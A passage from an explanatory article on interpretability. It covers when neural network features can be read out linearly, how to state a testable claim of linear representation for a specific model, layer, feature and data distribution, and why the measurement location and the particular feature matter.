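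Helpful overlap can fail on unusual inputs. If only one of the two features in the example is present, both readouts are 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 then removes both the false reading and the true one. These errors are systematic, so they add directly if several layers store the same pair in the same way.

Other features need a nonlinear readout even on ordinary inputs. In one autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a ReLU after it. The activation was still a sum of word directions for both groups. A later MLP could use the less frequent words because it also applies a nonlinear function to its readouts, but a linear probe would miss many of them.

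### What a linear claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue that a general claim of linear representation is hard to test. A strong version, that networks represent all their features linearly, fails as soon as someone finds one exception. A weak version, that they represent some features linearly, can survive any number of exceptions. Their requirement that each claim name its model, layer, feature and data avoids both problems. Formally, a feature is linearly represented at location l of a model, on inputs from a distribution D, if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

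E[loss(W h_l(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where h_l(x) is the activation at location l for input x, y(x) is the feature's true value and E is the average over inputs from D. The researcher also has to choose the loss and the tolerance ε.

For example, a claim might be that "this text is French" is linearly readable from the residual stream after layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of ordinary web pages, with at most 1 percent of pages misclassified. A linear probe that misclassified 5 percent of those pages would disprove the claim, provided there was enough data to train a good probe.

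Even at a fixed location, whether a test finds linear structure depends on the feature. Lee and colleagues review work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could predict a country's capital but not a company's chief executive. Linear relations tended to appear when the two names often occurred together in the training data. Averaging such results into one score for a layer would hide this difference.

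A model can write, move, recode or erase a feature between one layer and the next, so it matters where the feature is measured. A layer number may not be precise enough, since probes on the residual stream and on the normalized input to the MLP can give different results at the same depth. A claim about a whole circuit needs evidence at each location and for each connection between them. Even if each layer's reconstruction is accurate, a replacement model can still fail when all of them run together.
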